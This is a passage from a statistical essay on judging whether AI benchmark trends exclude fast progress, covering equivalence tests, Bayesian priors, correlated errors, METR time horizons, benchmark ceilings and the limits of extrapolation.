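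The power of the test also depends on how far the true slope lies below the required one. The following table shows how many quarterly scores the slope test needs for 80% power, when the required slope is four points a year and the scatter is 3 points:

| True slope (points a year) | Quarterly scores needed | Length of record (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 23 | 5.5 |
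| 3.5 | 36 | 8.75 |

If the true slope is 1.5, the slope test has about 75% power with 12 scores and roughly 40% with six half-yearly scores. The test on the projected level needs more data. With the same slope and a true level of 50 today, it has about 47% power with 12 scores and needs about 18 scores to reach 80%.

These figures assume that the dates are known in advance, which is rarely true of model releases. Shieh examined a similar problem in regressions where the researcher cannot choose the values of the predictor. Simple formulas that ignored this overstated the power of the slope tests by 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points. The error is small but always optimistic, so it makes sense to plan for a few more scores than the formula requires.

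Campbell's simulation results are less encouraging. He concluded that reasonable power requires wide margins, very large samples or both. He generated 10,000 data sets for each of many combinations of sample size, noise and number of predictors, with samples of 180 to 3,500 independent observations. In one case, with 180 observations, two predictors and a true effect of zero, the test had no chance of showing equivalence at any margin below 0.115.

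A dozen scores can be enough in the running example, although Campbell needed hundreds of observations, because a steep trend is much easier to exclude than a faint association. Campbell's margins ran from 0.01 to 0.25 in standardized units (standard deviations of the outcome per standard deviation of the predictor). In those units, a slope of four points a year over the 12 quarters is about 0.75. For a claim about a target and a date, the original units are better, because the standardized value changes with the length of the record even if the trend does not.

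A test can have no power at all only if it is two-sided. If the 90% interval is wider than the distance between the margins, it can't fit inside them, no matter where the estimate falls. In Shieh's example with ten people, the margins for the slope are 0.25 and 0.75. The estimate, 0.498, is almost exactly in the middle, but the 90% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.85, so TOST cannot reject.

Shieh's alternative, an extension of a test by Anderson and Hauck, does reject in this example. It rejects when the estimate is so close to the middle that this would happen only 5% of the time if the true slope were at one of the margins. Counsell and Cribbie also prefer the Anderson–Hauck test to TOST for regression coefficients, though they find that both need large samples. The test's error rate is approximately right, but critics have pointed out that it can reject however noisy the data are. In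 Shieh's example, it leads to the conclusion that the slope is within the margins even though an ordinary 90% interval extends well beyond both, which is unlikely to convince a skeptic. Someone who only needs to exclude fast progress can avoid the dispute by using a one-sided test, which always has some chance of rejecting.

### The probability that progress is too slow

A p-value is not the probability of a hypothesis, so an analyst who wants the probability that the slope is below the required four needs Bayesian statistics. The analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each slope was before the data came in. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution, and the share of the posterior below four is the probability that progress is too slow.

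The Bayesian answer matches the test if the prior treats all slopes as equally plausible and the prior for the scatter is a standard, uninformative one. The posterior is then a t distribution centered on the estimated slope, with the standard error as its scale. The probability that the slope is below four is exactly one minus the p-value, which is 98.4% with 12 scores. The same applies to the other two quantities. The probability of being below 62 in three years is about 94% for the underlying level and about 90% for a single score.

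Few people really think that a slope of 500 points a year is as plausible as a slope of two. Suppose that an optimist expects about five points a year, based on earlier benchmarks, and a pessimist expects about one. Each describes their expectation with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is one point a year. If the standard errors of the two records count as known, which simplifies the calculation, the probability that the slope is below four is:

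| Prior | Before any scores | After six half-yearly scores | After 12 quarterly scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All slopes equally plausible | undefined | 92% | 98% |
| Optimist (about 5 points a year) | 16% | 57% | 85% |
| Pessimist (about 1 point a year) | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The first row uses the t distribution, as above. The pessimist was almost certain before seeing any scores, so the data contribute little to the high final probability. The optimist changes their mind considerably but still does not reach 95% with 12 scores. In both cases the standard error is at least as large as the standard deviation of the prior, so the prior counts for at least as much as the data. With 24 quarterly scores, the data would have about eight times the weight of the prior, and the optimist and the pessimist would largely agree if the estimated slope was still 1.5.

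An author who reports a posterior probability should therefore also report it under a prior that favors the opposite conclusion. If the probability that progress is too slow remains high under a prior that favors fast progress, readers don't have to decide which prior is right.

Another common Bayesian method is the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. In its default form, one hypothesis is that the slope is exactly zero and the other allows a range of slopes, so it doesn't test whether the slope is below four. If the true slope is two, for instance, progress is too slow, but with enough data the Bayes factor will strongly favor a nonzero slope.

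Campbell compared default Bayes factors with a two-step procedure that runs a significance test and then, if the result is nonsignificant, an equivalence test. In his simulations the two methods often reached the same conclusion, but how often depended heavily on the equivalence margin and the Bayes factor he required. They disagreed in some of his real examples. In data on the salaries of 397 professors, years since the doctorate was significantly associated with salary (p = 0.027), but the Bayes factor was only 1.4, which is close to no evidence either way.

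The same data show how a prior that nobody chose can affect the result. Campbell compared a model that predicts salary from sex with one that leaves sex out. Two functions in a popular software package gave Bayes factors of 4.5 and 6.2 in favor of including sex, because their default priors differ. With a threshold of 6, the first result is inconclusive and the second counts as strong evidence.

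## Standard errors when the data are successive model releases

The bound of 3.32 points a year in the running example depends on a standard error of 1.00, which assumes that the 12 scores have independent errors. The errors of successive AI models' scores are rarely independent. If one model scores above the trend line, the next probably will too, so the second score adds less information than an independent one would. The textbook formula does not account for this, so its standard error is usually too small.

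Underestimating the standard error leads to false claims that a trend exists in an ordinary significance test. In an equivalence test, it leads to false claims that a trend is too small to matter, because it lowers the upper confidence bound and excludes slopes that the data allow.

### Neighboring dates

Models released within a few months of each other tend to have similar hardware, training data and methods behind them. They often lie on the same side of the line, especially when progress comes in bursts. Correlation between errors at different dates is known as autocorrelation. In the simplest model, each error has a correlation of ρ with the next one, ρ² with the one after that, and so on. For a long record with even spacing, the true standard error is then about

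√( (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) )

times the textbook one. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √3, or about 1.7. The running example changes as follows:

| Correlation between neighboring errors | Standard error | Upper bound (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.23 | 3.73 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 3.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.74 | 4.65 |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 5.83 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the bound is above the required slope of four and the p-value rises from 0.016 to about 0.09, so the data no longer exclude that slope. They exclude it only if the correlation is below about 0.3.

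With 12 scores, two effects multiply to give the factor of 1.7. Because the errors drift together, the estimated slope varies 1.43 times as much as the formula allows. The fitted line also follows some of the drift, so the scores lie closer to it than to the true line, which contributes a further factor of 1.17. An analyst who ignored a correlation of 0.5 would wrongly exclude a true slope of four roughly 15% of the time, three times the intended rate.

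One remedy is to include the correlation in the model, as Dixon and Pechmann did for their amphibian counts. Another is to use an autocorrelation-robust standard error, such as Newey and West's, which keeps the ordinary least-squares line but adds the products of neighboring errors to the variance. Both require estimating the correlation from the data, which is nearly impossible with 12 scores. Because the fitted line absorbs part of the drift, a true correlation of 0.5 appears in the residuals as about 0.16 on average, give or take about 0.25, and a diagnostic test will usually miss it. It is safer to take the correlation from longer records of the same kind, or to report the bound for several values of the correlation, as in the table. If releases are irregular, the correlation should depend on the time between them rather than on their order.

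Simulations suggest that a trend equivalence test keeps roughly the right error rate if the analyst models the dependence correctly. In *Equivalence Tests for Repeated Measures*, Ng (2015) simulated studies of 10, 50 or 90 people, each measured three, five or seven times. When the true slope was exactly at the margin, the test wrongly classed it as negligible in at most 3.1% of data sets with 10 people, 5.6% with 50 and 6.3% with 90, compared with an intended 5%.

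But Ng generated the data from a model in which each person had a constant offset, and then fitted that same model, so the results don't show what happens when an analyst gets the correlation wrong. Everyone in the simulations also had a measurement at every date, so a person who always scored high did not affect the estimated slope. An AI model typically has one score at one date, so its offset does affect the estimated slope.

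### The supposed pause in global warming

The best-studied example of a short, autocorrelated series with a selected start date comes from climate science. In the early 2010s, many people claimed that global warming had paused after 1998, a year of record heat. More than two hundred articles discussed a pause, according to Risbey (2018). Starting a series in an unusually hot year lowers the fitted slope, because the first point is above the underlying trend.

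*Global temperature evolution* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill, 2017) examined one version of the claim, that warming was slower from 2001 to 2014 than from 1972 to 2000. In the widely used HadCRUT4 data set, temperatures rose by 0.0172 °C a year in the earlier period and by 0.0030 °C a year in the later one. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of a trend this low in a 14-year period chosen at random would have been less than 2%. This amounts to an equivalence test with the earlier rate as the margin, which the later trend passes.

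However, people noticed this period because its trend was low, so it was not a random choice. Rahmstorf and colleagues therefore simulated 10,000 records of 43 years with constant warming and random noise. In 31% of them, at least one 14-year stretch had a trend as low as the observed one. For GISTEMP, a data set that fills in missing Arctic measurements, the chance of a trend as low as observed was under 10% for a random period and 73% for the period with the lowest trend.

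Their simulations used independent noise, and autocorrelation would have made low stretches even more common. They also object to fitting a separate line to the later years, because that line can start higher or lower than the earlier one ended. When they required the two lines to meet in 2001, none of their five data sets showed a change of slope, even at 80% confidence.

Allowing for autocorrelation can narrow the interval, because the textbook standard error can be too large when neighboring errors tend to have opposite signs. In *Debunking the climate hiatus*, Rajaratnam, Romano and colleagues (2015) found that allowing for autocorrelation weakened the evidence for a slowdown in warming but strengthened the evidence that temperatures had risen between 1998 and 2013. The p-value for their strongest result came from resampling blocks of consecutive years. This method tends to understate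 uncertainty in records as short as 16 years, which contain few separate blocks, so the p-value deserves less trust than they give it.

Starting a chart of AI progress with a breakthrough model tends to make later progress look slower, just as starting a temperature chart in 1998, an unusually hot year, makes later warming look slower. If the analyst cannot justify the start date without looking at the scores, the simulation should include every start date that someone might have chosen.

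### Versions of the same base model

Developers often release several versions of one base model, the network produced by the first and largest stage of training. The versions share many strengths and weaknesses, so their errors are correlated. If m versions have the same release date and their errors have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of

√( 1 + (m − 1) r )

With three versions of each model and a correlation of 0.8 between their residuals, the standard error of the trend is about 1.6 times what it would be if the versions were independent. Testing more versions of the same models therefore improves the precision of the trend much less than adding the same number of independent points would.

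The usual remedy is a cluster-robust standard error, with each base model as a cluster. The analyst multiplies each version's error by the distance of its date from the average date, adds these products within each cluster, and then squares each cluster's sum. Errors with the same sign add up in the sum, so the analyst doesn't need to know the correlation. But this method needs many clusters, preferably dozens, and with few the standard error is usually too small.

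If the 12 scores in the running example came from four base models, the analyst would estimate the variance from four sums. A common adjustment takes the multiplier from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which raises it from 1.812 to 2.353. Even if the standard error stayed at 1.00, the bound would rise to 3.86.

The wild cluster bootstrap often works better with few clusters. The analyst fits a line with the slope fixed at four, flips the signs of all the residuals in randomly chosen clusters, and calculates the test statistic for the new data. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of statistics at least as low as the original. Four clusters allow only 16 patterns of signs, so the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/16, or 0.0625, and the test can't reject at the 5% level however flat the scores look. Variants with more elaborate random weights produce smaller p-values,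 but four base models are still very little evidence.

If a developer has released models throughout the record and they all score, say, two points too high, this raises the fitted line but hardly changes its slope. The analyst can remove the effect by giving each developer its own intercept. A strong developer that entered recently is harder to handle, because the analyst cannot separate its advantage from general progress using the data.

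### The same questions for every model

Every model in a benchmark's record answers the same questions, so a different set would have changed all the scores at once. If every score moved by the same amount, the slope would stay the same. METR (2026) similarly notes that the error bars on a single time horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, but are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models because the models' results are correlated.

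The slope does change if new questions suit early and late models differently. METR (2026) revised its suite in January, increasing it from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the slope from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8. METR attributes this change mainly to the shifts in horizons, although the two estimates also use somewhat different sets of models.

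A bootstrap that resamples only the models would miss the error that comes from the choice of tasks. In each repetition, the analyst should also draw a new set of tasks with replacement, recalculate every model's score on that set, and refit the line. The standard deviation of the slopes over thousands of repetitions is the standard error. If the tasks come in families of similar tasks, the analyst should draw whole families instead of individual tasks.

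METR computes its published error bars by resampling task families, tasks and attempts separately for each model. These error bars measure the uncertainty in each model's horizon but not the correlation between different models' errors, so an analyst who treats those errors as independent can get the wrong standard error for the trend. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), examined how resampling tasks, attempts and models affected its forecast. In it, METR expressed low confidence in the trend for 2024–2025 alone, which was based on seven frontier models.

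Leaving out one model or benchmark at a time is a simpler check. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models that answer without first reasoning in writing, and its main doubling time was robust to this check. In a variant with longer tasks, however, the interval for the doubling time ran from 155 to 612 days. The check can detect a trend that depends on one model or benchmark, but it can't replace a standard error.

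### What dominates the uncertainty in METR's chart

In March, METR (2026) examined the assumptions behind its chart and concluded that the choice of tasks was the most important source of uncertainty. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%, which usually kept them within the existing intervals. A handful of tasks could have as large an effect. When the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, were excluded, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a small group of research-engineering tasks on which it did very well. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%.

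Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, built a fuller statistical model of the same data, covering 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The probability of success depends on the system's ability and the task's difficulty. Difficulty is a smooth function of the time humans need, plus a random deviation for the task's family and another for the task itself.

The model also allows repeated attempts at a task to be correlated. If they were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore contain much less information than eight independent results, and the model gives them less weight.

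Horizons change most for systems whose horizons are between about 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these move outside METR's 95% intervals. The difficulty curve is nearly flat for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, so a system needs much less additional ability to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian do not estimate a new trend or challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart, and their model does not use release dates. After rescaling, their ability scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), which suggests that a trend line through the scores would have nearly the same slope as METR's.

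*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimates the trend, the AI systems' abilities and the tasks' difficulty in a single model. Its estimated doubling time is 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which matches METR's 131 days. Moss considers the interval too narrow because the model treats the human completion times as known. So far, new tasks have changed the estimated trend much more than new statistical methods have. An analyst checking how far to trust an exclusion based on this chart should therefore begin by resampling the tasks.

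### Scores with different precision

The newest scores are often the least precise because few tasks are hard enough for the strongest models to fail. In METR's original suite, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate, compared with about twice for the first GPT-4. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks.

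Unequal noise matters because scores at the ends of a record influence the slope most, while the textbook formula assumes that all scores are equally noisy. If the last three of the 12 scores in the running example had twice the typical error of the others, the true standard error would be about 17% larger than the textbook one, and the bound would be about 3.6.

An analyst can give precise scores more weight. If measurement error were the only reason that scores missed the line, the best weight would be one divided by its variance. But models also differ in how good they are for their date, and asking them more questions does not reduce those differences. The weight should therefore be

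1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

where vᵢ is the variance of the measurement error and τ² is the variance of the models' true levels around the line. Without τ², a single model with a very large test could dominate the trend. A short record gives only a rough estimate of τ², so it makes sense to compare the weighted and unweighted slopes.

### Best-so-far curves

Many charts of AI progress show the highest score reached by any model up to each date. Such a best-so-far curve can never fall. If the underlying level never changed and 12 quarterly scores varied around it by 3 points, as in the running example, the curve would still rise by chance by about 1.5 points a year on average, which is as steep as the slope in the example.

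The upward bias makes it harder to claim that progress is too slow, but the curve can also greatly overstate the evidence for that claim. A lucky early score may remain the record for two years while the typical model improves. The analyst then has about eight identical quarterly points in a row, all repeating one score. The textbook standard error treats them as separate measurements, which makes them look like precise evidence of no progress.

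Dropping the repeated points solves only part of the problem. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) fits its trend line only to models whose horizon is higher than that of every earlier model. Each of these models counts once, but a model is more likely to be included if its measurement error is positive.

A claim about typical progress is better tested on scores chosen by a rule that ignores the results, such as taking each developer's main model every year. When the claim is about the best model, the analyst can simulate scores for all the models released, with an underlying slope of four points a year and realistic correlations, then construct the best-so-far curve and fit a line to it. The p-value is the share of simulated slopes at least as low as the observed one. The simulation needs the number and dates of all the models tested, including those that never set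 a record, which published charts often leave out.

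## Checking that the measure could have shown a rise

In the running example, the slope test excludes a rise of four points a year. This is evidence about the models only if the benchmark would have registered faster progress. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the same reading whatever the temperature, so the estimated trend is zero with a very small standard error. A benchmark can be stuck in the same way, and the standard error can't be used to detect the problem.

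Medical researchers met this problem in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an established one. If both groups of patients do equally well, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have. Neither will seem to work if many patients stop taking their pills or doctors measure symptoms badly. These flaws, which normally hide a drug's benefit, help the new drug pass a non-inferiority trial.

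The ICH guideline *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues* discusses this as assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Part of the evidence for it is that similar past trials have reliably detected the established drug's effect, and part is that the new trial was properly conducted.

Adding a third group that receives a placebo gives more direct evidence. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a working drug. The established drug then serves as a positive control, a case known to score well that shows whether the measure can register the effect. For a benchmark, the positive control could be human experts. If they score 70 on the same questions, a score of 62 is attainable. In a case discussed later, the positive control is a group of superforecasters, people selected for their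 record of unusually accurate forecasts.

It helps to have controls at several capability levels, because a benchmark that gives one model a high score may still miss differences between weaker models. An evaluator could test a small and a large version of the same model, or test one model with different amounts of time to reason. If differences that are obvious elsewhere don't appear in the scores, a small slope on that benchmark is weak evidence that capability barely rose.

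### Ceilings

Suppose the models in the running example had really improved by four points a year, but faults in the benchmark kept the average score from rising above 49. If the models reached this ceiling a little over a year into the record, the fitted line would rise by 1.5 points a year and stand at 50 today, as it does in the example. The analyst would be unlikely to notice the bend, because the capped trend is never more than 1.4 points from the fitted line, while individual scores scatter by 3.

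Faulty test cases can put a ceiling on scores. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only 84%.

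Scores can exceed this limit because some correct solutions happen to pass a flawed test. A model can also pass by reproducing the original solution from its training data, and OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A score well above 84% may therefore partly reflect memorization.

A ceiling of this kind is likely when the strongest models all fail the same questions. The analyst can then check those questions by hand, or submit correct solutions written by people who have not seen the tests.

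Time horizons have no maximum, but METR can run out of long tasks. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took humans 16 hours or more. METR added its warning about such long horizons in May 2026, when it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It put that model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR thought the suite could still show that a much more capable model was ahead, but not by how much.

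This ceiling shows up as a widening interval. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had already noted this for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A test that accounts for these intervals will tend to be inconclusive, as it should be. An analyst who instead records "at least 16 hours" as 16 for several models in a row will wrongly conclude that horizons stopped rising. Censored regression avoids this error by treating such values as lower limits.

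Harder tasks are the better remedy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations in November 2026. The update includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 16-hour warning therefore applies to the older suite.

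Measures can also have a floor. In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America also reports this). If the only score is the share of useful designs, a model stays at zero even as its designs go from hopeless to nearly useful, so a flat record at zero can't show that models aren't improving.

### Gaps in difficulty

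A benchmark may have many easy questions and many hard ones but few in between. Once a model can solve the easy questions, further improvement raises its score only a little until it begins to solve the hard ones.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in 25 popular benchmarks. It estimated each question's difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the results of models of widely varying ability. In eight benchmarks, the longest stretch without a question covered at least a tenth of the scale. The longest, 0.217, was in AMC23, a set of 40 mathematics problems. Small benchmarks naturally have larger gaps, but HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, had one of 0.165.

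They also proved that gaps in difficulty between a benchmark's questions limit which improvements it can detect. Suppose a model's success rate rises by at least a fixed amount throughout some interval of difficulty. If the interval is no wider than the largest gap, the improvement may lie entirely inside that gap and leave the success rate on every question unchanged. In that worst case, the test detects the improvement no more often than it raises a false alarm, however many times the model repeats the questions. If the interval is wider than the largest gap, enough repetition will reveal the improvement.

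Real improvements are seldom so neatly confined. In the statistical model that Sun and colleagues used to estimate difficulty, a gain in ability raises the chance of success on every question, so no gap hides it completely. The chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of −3 and the other half a difficulty of 3. A rise in ability from −4 to −2 adds 23 percentage points to the score. An equal rise from −1 to 1, midway between the two difficulties, adds only 10. A steady improvement in ability would therefore look like a slowdown, followed by an acceleration as ability approached the difficulty of the harder questions.

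A plateau in the middle of the score range, with models solving most questions either nearly always or almost never, is a sign of a gap in difficulty. New questions of intermediate difficulty can fill it. Sun and colleagues produced such questions by using a language model to rewrite existing ones. Adding three to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. But the additions change the benchmark, so the analyst has to test the earlier models on them too.

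### A measure that changes partway

METR's larger task suite raised the slope of its trend in January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation, which lowered the slope.

The mistake was in how METR fitted the curve showing each model's success rate falling as tasks get longer. METR explains that its program penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The strongest models still succeed at many of the longest tasks, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overstated their horizons. Weak models' horizons were understated. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

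Cutting a horizon by 20% lowers it by 0.32 doublings. If the cut grew steadily from nothing to 20% over a two-year record, the slope would fall by 0.16 doublings a year without any change in the models. The corrected slope is the better estimate, but an analyst who copied each value when METR first published it would mix uncorrected and corrected values. Models measured just before March would have inflated horizons and later ones would not, so progress would appear to slow down.

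An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope in doublings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Counting humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis could not test one bias that might affect the trend. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, those tasks would appear too short, and the newest models' horizons would be too low.

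The clearest sign that a measure has changed is that the same model scores differently before and after. Analysts should check for this even when nobody has announced a revision, because some indexes, such as the one used by the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, shift over time. The safest remedy is to score every model on one version. If that is impossible, scoring a few models on both versions can show how large the shift is.

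Without such models, the analyst has to estimate the shift from the trend data, which makes the slope estimate less precise. If the benchmark in the running example had changed after six of the 12 scores, allowing for a jump of unknown size would double the slope's standard error to 2.03. Even if the estimated slope stayed at 1.5, the upper confidence bound would rise from 3.32 to 5.2, and the test would no longer rule out a rise of four points a year.

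### Error in the explanatory variable

Many analysts plot scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, instead of time. Developers often keep this number secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Random errors in the estimates spread the points sideways and make the fitted line flatter. This effect is called attenuation. On average,

fitted slope ≈ true slope × σₓ² / (σₓ² + σᵤ²)

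where σₓ² is the variance of the true values of the explanatory variable and σᵤ² is the variance of the errors in it.

Suppose a score truly rises by 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the required slope is 10. On a base-10 log scale, the models' true compute has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the compute estimates have errors of 0.3, or about a factor of two. These errors multiply the fitted slope by 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.735, which reduces it to about 8.8. With a standard error of 0.6, the upper bound is 9.8, so the test wrongly excludes a slope of 10 or more. Adding models would make this worse, because the upper bound would move closer to 8.8.

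If the analyst knows how large the errors are, they can correct the slope and its bound by dividing both by 0.735, which gives 12 and 13.3. If the size of the errors is uncertain, the bound should be higher still. If the slope becomes steeper when the analyst keeps only the models with well-documented compute, errors in the compute figures may be flattening it.

Release dates are usually known, so measurement error flattens trends over time much less. But if the claim is about when developers first had a capability, the delay before release matters. In the running example, random variation of three months in that delay would make a true slope of four points a year appear to be about 3.7.

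Attenuation also affects METR's success curves, because task lengths are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For some tasks it has only an expert's or a researcher's estimate, and 80% of these fall within a factor of four. These errors flatten the curves, which tends to lengthen the strongest models' horizons, as the penalty does.

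To correct for this, METR tried SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). The analyst adds increasing amounts of noise to the data, records how the result changes, and extrapolates back to what it would be with no noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but made little difference for models before Opus 4.5. Errors in task length therefore probably made the trend over time too steep here, even though they flattened the curves the trend is based on. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

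### Bounds that are too low to believe

Suppose an evaluator gives the best available model a new set of questions every quarter. Older models remain available, so the true level cannot fall, but noise can still make the fitted slope negative. If the estimate is −2.0 points a year and the standard error is 1.00, the upper bound is −2.0 + 1.645 = −0.36. Taken literally, this bound would rule out every slope the true level could have, including zero.

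A negative bound is not especially strong evidence of slow progress. If the true slope is zero, a correct procedure gives a bound below zero 5% of the time, and this is one of those times unless something is wrong with the measure or the standard error. A bound slightly above zero can result from just as much luck, so it helps to report the bound that a typical repeat of the study would give if the true slope were zero, which is 1.64 here. A bound much lower than that is tight because of luck or a fault in the measure or the standard error.

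Particle physicists faced this problem when several experiments gave negative estimates for the square of the neutrino's mass, which cannot be negative. In 1998, Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins proposed a solution. For each possible true value, their method ranks the results that could occur by how probable each one is under that value, relative to its probability under the possible value that fits it best. It then selects results from the top of the ranking until their total probability reaches, say, 90%. The confidence interval consists of all the true values for which the observed result is among those selected.

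The Feldman–Cousins method prevents empty intervals. It also removes the analyst's choice between reporting an upper bound and a two-sided interval, because the same calculation produces either one. When analysts make that choice after looking at the data, the real error rate can be higher than the stated one.

Physicists searching for the Higgs boson at CERN developed another method, called CLs. For a slope, it uses the ratio

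CLs = P(estimate this low or lower, given the slope being tested) / P(estimate this low or lower, given a slope of zero)

and excludes the slope only if the ratio is below 0.05. With the estimate of −2.0, the ordinary test rejects a slope of 0.5, because an estimate this low would occur only 0.6% of the time. But it would occur only 2.3% of the time with a slope of zero, so the ratio is 0.27 and CLs does not exclude 0.5. The method protects against excluding slopes that the data can hardly distinguish from no progress. In exchange, its bounds are looser than a 5% error rate requires.

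The table compares the upper bounds for a standard error of 1.00, treated as known. (This is why the first bound is slightly below the 3.32 calculated earlier.)

| Estimated slope | Ordinary bound | Feldman–Cousins (90% interval) | CLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 3.18 |
| 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| −1.0 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| −2.0 | −0.36 | 0.40 | 1.05 |

The methods differ little at an estimate of 1.5, so the running example does not need them. They matter when the estimate is near or below the lowest possible value. CLs is the more cautious choice for someone who wants to claim that progress is slow.

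Both methods rely on the stated standard error, so neither can detect a ceiling. If a benchmark is stuck at 49 with little noise in its scores, the standard error is small, and both methods will exclude even slow progress. An analyst who gets an implausibly low bound should look for a ceiling, a change in the measure or an underestimated standard error before choosing a method to correct the bound.

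## When a past slope says something about the future

In the running example, 12 quarterly scores show that the benchmark has been rising by less than four points a year. To conclude that models will not reach 62 within three years, the analyst also has to assume that whatever produced the past slope will continue. No confidence level covers this persistence assumption. The 5% error rate accounts for noise in the 2.75 years of data, but not for a change of trend in the next three years.

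Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new training method will soon raise the slope well above four and bring the models to 62. The claim then has at most a 70% chance of being right, and a smaller standard error can't increase that chance. The projected dates at which language models will match superforecasters on ForecastBench, the subject of the next section, also assume that the past slope will continue.

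Nobody can prove in advance that a trend will continue, but several past trends in AI research show how extrapolation can go wrong.

### Extrapolating from model size

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions. The best language model they tested solved 6.9% of them. They calculated that if accuracy kept rising in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (its adjustable numbers) to reach 40%. The largest model they tested, GPT-3, had 1.75 × 10^11.

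Their results for four sizes of GPT-2 give roughly the same figure. Accuracy rose from 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% with 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, the remaining 33 points require 26 more tenfold increases. The upper confidence bound on the least-squares slope, which allows for sampling error, is about 1.7 points per tenfold increase. Even at that rate, closing the gap would take about 10^29 parameters.

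Google's Minerva passed 40% in June 2022, about 15 months after the MATH paper, scoring 50.3% with 540 billion parameters. The 2021 trend implied about 10% at that size. Google had trained the model further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva also wrote out its working, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. With a single attempt per problem, Minerva scored 33.6%.

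The forecast was explicitly about size alone, and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that large gains would probably need new algorithms. In that sense they were right. In their own results, extra training on mathematics let a model with 0.1 billion parameters match one 130 times larger, so size was not the only thing that mattered. But when they had models write out a solution before answering, which was one of the methods that later worked, accuracy fell. An analyst looking for promising alternatives in 2021 could reasonably have dismissed this one.

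A trend can also change direction. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and the organizers selected eleven. The slopes were negative, so an equivalence test on data like these would tend to rule out any worthwhile improvement with size.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the eleven tasks with PaLM, the Google model from which Minerva was built. The largest version was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original comparison. As size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on a seventh, and kept falling on the other four. When the prompt included one solved example, three of those four also turned upward and the last became flat.

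Their tentative explanation is that each task contains a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. One prompt tells the model to treat 998+109 as text and give its first digit, which is 9. A model that does the sum gets 1107 and answers 1. Small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models do the sum, and large enough models may follow the instruction. Under this explanation, falling scores are partly a sign of growing ability, and the slope is little help in predicting when scores will start to rise.

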